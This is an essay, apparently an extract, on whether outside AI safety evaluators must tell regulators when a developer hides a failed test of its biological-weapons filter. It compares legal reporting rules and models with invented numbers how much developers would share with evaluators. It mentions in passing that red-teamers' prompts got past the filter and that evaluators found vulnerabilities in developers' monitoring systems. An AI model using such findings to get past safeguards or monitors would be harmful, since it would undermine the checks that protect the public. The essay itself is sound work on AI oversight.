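The evaluator didn't write the risk report, so it hasn't deceived anyone, but it is the only outsider who knows the report is misleading.

The closest real dispute, over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, was milder. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR objected to how Anthropic described an uncertain estimate, not to a missing test, and Anthropic let it publish the criticism.

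An evaluator whose client lets it publish has less need to go to a regulator, although publishing can be slow. Anthropic released its report on 14 August, and METR's two reviews followed 67 and 83 days later.

Evaluators' own rules may also keep their staff from speaking without the client's permission. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff should comment on developers only where public information supports what they say. Under such a rule, an employee who knew about the sixth test could not even hint at it in public, which leaves the option of telling an official in confidence.

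### Five rules applied to the refusal

Whichever rule applied, the evaluator would first check that it had understood the records. The sixth test might have used an older version of the filter, which could make the omission harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. Suppose the developer concedes that the test used the current filter and still refuses to change its report.

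An evaluator acting as an advocate would now keep the client's secret. Under a rule like Opinion 314, it could not lie to an official or sign anything that repeated the misleading claim, but it would not have to volunteer information about the sixth test. If the risk report named the evaluator as a reviewer, the evaluator's silence might help mislead readers, so it would have to ask the developer to remove its name, and withdraw if the developer refused.

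A rule modelled on section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act would require the evaluator to raise the matter within the company first. Once the evaluator decided that the omission was probably illegal, it would tell management and the responsible board committee. If the omission was serious and management still refused to act, the evaluator would report it to the full board. If the board didn't notify the regulator within a day, the evaluator would.

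The developer could end this process early by correcting the risk report, and the regulator would never learn that the developer had hidden a failed test. The process also can't begin unless the omission is illegal, so it wouldn't apply where risk reports are purely voluntary.

An evaluator with the same duty as a British bank's auditor would have reported to the regulator before the developer refused anything, and would have had to report even if the developer had agreed to the correction.

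An English expert witness's overriding duty covers the expert's own evidence. Under the same rule, an evaluator whose review the developer had commissioned for the regulator would have to describe the sixth test in it. If the developer told the evaluator to leave the test out, the evaluator could ask the regulator for directions after giving the developer notice. But the evaluator would have no duty to police the developer's separate risk report, and the developer could shelve the review and hire someone else.

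From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. The claim that the filter "held up in testing" looks like a violation, and the developer could hardly plead good faith when its own records contain the failed test. California's version of this ban has applied since January 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as nearly identical apart from Illinois's audits.

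The evaluator's position in Illinois depends on why the developer hired it. If the review was voluntary, the Act gives the evaluator no duties. The Act requires the state to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but the listed incidents mostly involve actual harm or loss of control and do not include a failed test.

An annual auditor, which developers will need from 2028, would have to do more. The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which contains both the rules on safety frameworks and the ban on misleading statements. Lawyers disagree about the audit's scope, but this wording largely settles that it excludes the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. The auditor would have to describe the omission as a material deviation, explain the developer's reasons and recommend improvements.

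The developer would then send the state a redacted copy. It could remove the prompts that got past the filter, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was embarrassing. If it removed the whole finding anyway, the auditor would have no duty to tell anyone. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain these documents sometimes, but they didn't create a routine way to do so.

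| Rule | What the evaluator does after the refusal | When the regulator hears |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate's rule | Keeps quiet, and withdraws if its name would help to mislead | Never from the evaluator |
| Section 10A ladder | Goes to the board, then to the regulator if the board does nothing | Within two business days of the board receiving the report |
| Direct reporting duty | Nothing new, because it has already reported | Before the refusal |
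| Expert witness's duty | Includes the test in its own report | When the developer submits that report, if it ever does |
| Illinois, voluntary review | Nothing | Never from the evaluator |
| Illinois, annual audit | Describes the omission in a signed report | Up to 30 days after the developer receives the report, with redactions |

### Is a regulator an adverse party to a developer?

The advocate's rule makes most sense if the regulator is the developer's opponent, and developers have some reason to see the regulator as one. Illinois can fine a large developer for a misleading statement, though a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, even for the smallest company under the Act's stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow orders suspending a model, which could cost a developer far more.

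Developers also worry about confidentiality. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. In Illinois, a developer can't be sure who will read a confidential incident report, because officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as long as they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

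Governments also buy AI and compete with developers for control over it. In early 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. If the department had also held a confidential report of a failed safeguard test, Anthropic could reasonably have feared that officials would use it in that unrelated dispute. Some developers may also fear that officials who understand how capable the models are will try to merge the companies into a national programme.

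These good reasons for a developer to hire lawyers have to be weighed against how little officials can learn about frontier AI on their own. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI progress is accelerating, because most of the research happens inside the companies. Estimates based on published information can differ from those based on internal data. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

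Safeguards are even harder to observe from outside. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that it hadn't noticed earlier, and revised a past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. If the company had left this out, it is hard to see how an official would have discovered it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, but his verdict assumed that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The developer in the invented case has made such an omission.

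Unlike the IRS, which receives far too many returns to examine them all, a regulator could read every frontier developer's risk report, since only a handful of companies write them. Anthropic's ran to 186 pages, which is manageable for an agency. But reading the reports would let the regulator check few of the claims in them. If a developer ran six tests and reported five, for example, the regulator could not learn about the sixth from the report.

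A regulator is sometimes an adverse party to a developer. If the Illinois Attorney General sues over a misleading statement, for example, the developer can fight the case like any defendant. But the state is also one of the readers who rely on the developer's published risk reports. The ABA's Tax Section saw the IRS in a similar way until a revenue agent took an adversarial position.

The evaluator does not represent the developer in either situation. The IRS was opposed to Amerada Hess when it demanded the papers of the company's auditor, Arthur Young, but this didn't make Arthur Young the company's advocate. An evaluator whose contract makes it a purely private adviser has a better claim to an advocate's silence, but it should not let the developer present its review to the public as an independent check.

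Some evaluators have financial ties to governments. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors. It discloses both relationships, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A developer that sees governments as opponents might also worry about the public money, because an evaluator that reported it to the AI Office could be reporting it to another client. A statutory duty would help, because the law would require the report and the evaluator would not be doing a favour for a government that pays it.

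### Would developers stop sharing problems?

Mark Johnson feared that taxpayers would stop trusting advisers who also served the government. A developer could similarly argue that if evaluators must report what they find, its staff will tell them less, and the evaluators will have fewer chances to get problems fixed.

The objection can be tested with a simple illustration. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

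- A developer shares a problem with its evaluator with probability *q*.
- It then fixes the problem privately with probability *f*.
- If it doesn't, and the evaluator has a duty to report, the evaluator reports the problem with probability *r*.

Without a duty, a problem gets fixed with probability *q* × *f*. With a duty, somebody deals with it, either through a private fix or through a report, with probability *q* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*). But *q* will probably be lower, because the developer is more cautious. The duty does better overall if *q* falls by a proportion smaller than

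1 − *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*).

Suppose *f* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.9. The limit is then 37.5%. If a developer has 100 problems and would share 80 of them without a duty to report, it fixes 48. With the duty, sharing can fall to 50 problems before the total is no better than 48, because the developer fixes 30 of those 50 and the evaluator reports 18 of the 20 left unfixed.

The limit moves a lot with the assumptions:

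| Chance of a private fix (*f*) | Chance of a report if there is no fix (*r*) | Largest fall in sharing before the duty does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 67.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 16.7% |

The candour objection is therefore strong when a developer nearly always fixes the problems its evaluators find, and weak when it often doesn't. The last row also applies if the regulator acts on only a third of the reports it gets, because the reports it ignores don't lead to fixes.

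The illustration assumes that all problems are equally serious and that a report is equivalent to a private fix. It also leaves out the harm from mistaken reports, which makes the duty look better than it is. Two other assumptions make the duty look worse than it is, namely that nobody ever fixes a problem the developer keeps to itself and that the threat of a report doesn't make the developer fix more. The SEC believes that section 10A does give auditors that kind of leverage.

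Developers would also be selective about what they hid. Under an escalation process like section 10A's, a developer that intends to fix a problem has little to fear from sharing it, because a fix ends the process. Developers have most reason to hide problems they don't intend to fix, and those would have remained unfixed without the duty anyway. The duty would do harm mainly because developers often won't know how expensive a fix will be when a problem first comes up, so they would also hide some problems they might otherwise have fixed.

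The illustration is least reassuring for evaluators who work by invitation, because a developer that dislikes the duty can stop inviting them, and *q* then falls to zero for every problem. METR has long been cautious about its position. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that any expansion into this work would depend partly on whether governments mandated access and companies were keen to give it.

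A duty to report is less likely to harm the public if the law gives the evaluator access to the developer's records. Suppose the evaluator can search those records and finds half of the problems that the developer doesn't mention. Without a duty to report, the evaluator learns of 90 of the 100 problems and the developer fixes 54. If the duty halves the number of problems the developer shares, from 80 to 40, the evaluator still learns of 70, and about 67 are dealt with. Without compulsory access, the same fall in sharing would leave the public worse off, with about 38 problems dealt with instead of 48. With access, the duty would do harm only if the developer shared fewer than 13 of the 100 problems.

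Illinois already requires developers to give annual auditors access, which removes much of the risk that a duty to report would create, though it has not given auditors that duty. Some risk would remain, because developers might keep fewer written records and staff could still be guarded in interviews. In the invented case, though, the evaluator found the sixth test in the files and didn't need anyone to confide in it.

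### Where the comparison with tax fails

Johnson's taxpayer wanted somebody "in his own corner", but a frontier developer already has lawyers, lobbyists and safety staff on its side. It hires an outside evaluator largely because outsiders won't take its word, so an evaluator that hides a failed test at the developer's request defeats the main purpose of hiring it.

Hiding a doubtful tax deduction also does less harm. Everyone else pays very slightly more, and the IRS can later collect the tax with interest. If the filter fails, people who have never used the model may be injured or killed, and no later payment would undo that. So it matters much more that an official hears about the problem while something can still be done.

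A third difference favours confidentiality. Nobody is in danger if the public learns about a doubtful deduction, but a full account of how testers got past a biological weapons filter would help someone who wanted to do the same. Evaluators do find weaknesses in safeguards, and METR says its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems each uncovered several novel vulnerabilities.

The risk that details could help attackers is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason not to tell a regulator. The evaluator could report only that the developer's published account leaves out a failed test of the biological weapons filter and that the records are at the developer's office, where an official could inspect them. A hacker who broke into the regulator's computers would learn very little from such a brief notice.

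METR (2026) judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report by how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was important. These tests distinguish fairly well between the prompts that beat the filter and the fact that the filter failed. Redacting the prompts would easily pass, but redacting the failure would not, because the failure changes the report's conclusion and revealing it teaches an attacker very little.

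The shortage of evaluators makes the choice harder. Taxpayers have thousands of advisers to choose from, so the tax system is barely affected if one loses clients by being too candid. But if the main developers stopped working with METR, the public would lose much of its independent information about frontier AI. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's essay about outside risk assessment, a reader compared the evaluator to someone whose sibling confides only in them. Telling their parents about something serious would lose them the sibling's trust, but keeping quiet would make them complicit. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning".

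A shortage of evaluators can also strengthen their position. If the law requires an audit and few firms can do one, a developer that dismisses its auditor may struggle to replace it. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and the international accounting firms could do the work. If he is right, developers will have more choice, which will reduce evaluators' leverage. For now, evaluators are few and mostly work by invitation, which leaves them in the weakest position to report a client.

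### Narrow or general duties to report

A general duty would require the evaluator to tell the regulator every important safety fact it learned. A narrow duty would apply only to certain findings, most plausibly uncorrected false statements to the public and imminent dangers.

The general duty would cover more cases. A developer might publish an accurate risk report about a model that an evaluator thinks is far too dangerous to release, and only a general duty would clearly require the evaluator to tell the regulator. But the evaluator would constantly have to decide which facts were important enough to report. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that an Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. METR's team could not agree on how to interpret Anthropic's internal data. An evaluator facing penalties for staying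 silent would probably report everything to be safe, and the regulator would have to work out what mattered.

The evaluator in the invented case only has to compare the published report with the records and ask whether learning about the sixth test would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. It doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is. The developer can avoid being reported by correcting what it has published, so the duty does little to restrict it beyond stopping it from continuing to mislead people. The trigger also fits existing law, because the uncorrected statement is probably illegal in California already and in Illinois from January.

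Evaluators would still have to use judgement in borderline cases. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, for example, might seem materially misleading to one evaluator and poorly worded to another. METR could criticise the wording openly, so it didn't need to decide whether to report it to a regulator.

A duty tied to false statements would also give developers a reason to say less. If a company had published only a vague assurance about its filter, the evaluator would have nothing to contradict. Shlegeris noticed a related problem with rating developers on whatever information they provide, since those doing surprisingly badly do better by disclosing nothing. The duty would therefore work best where the law also requires specific disclosures, as in Illinois, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the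 results when they release a new model.

An imminent-danger trigger would cover some of the risks that honest companies create. Illinois already requires developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and evaluators could have the same duty. But this trigger suits a gas leak better than a weak filter, which may cause no harm for a year and then fail to stop one determined person. Shlegeris expects the risks from current models to be "inconsequential up until shortly before they're severe". An evaluator that waits for imminent danger could therefore have very little time left.

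The illustration about candour also applies to narrow duties. If only half of the unfixed problems involve a false statement or an imminent danger, a narrow duty produces half as many reports, and the largest tolerable fall in sharing is about 23% instead of 37.5%. A narrow duty is therefore better than a general one only if developers fear it much less. They probably would, because a developer that tells the truth in public could discuss most of its problems with the evaluator without risking a report.

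Regulators could avoid some of these difficulties by routinely receiving the evaluator's full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing unredacted audit reports with regulators "in some cases". The evaluator would not have to accuse its client of anything, because the report would already include the sixth test. The evaluator would still need a duty to report problems that fall outside the audit's scope or arise between audits, since routine reports wouldn't cover them.

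The evaluator in the invented case should report the omission. It should first tell the developer's board and set a deadline of a few days, because the developer deserves a chance to overrule whoever refused the correction. If the board does nothing, the evaluator should tell the regulator about the false statement but leave out the prompts that got past the filter. If the evaluator learned that somebody was already using the weakness to make a weapon, it should go straight to the authorities.

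A legislature that required evaluators to report against a client's wishes would also have to protect those that did. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith auditing, which would apply only to auditors that followed established best practice. Without a safe harbour, the developer could sue the evaluator for breaking their agreement by reporting to the regulator.

In December 2026, the evaluator would have to decide without such a law. It could certainly refuse to let the developer use its name, and withdraw. A staff member who told California's Attorney General in confidence would probably have a defence against a trade secrets claim, because the omission is a suspected violation of state law. The firm might still face a claim for breach of contract. It should weigh that risk, but the stronger argument for silence is that other developers might stop inviting evaluators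 in, which would harm people who had no part in the decision. Even so, it is hard to justify leaving the public relying on a weapons filter that failed 7 times in 20, because evaluators' access does the public little good if they keep such findings quiet to protect it.
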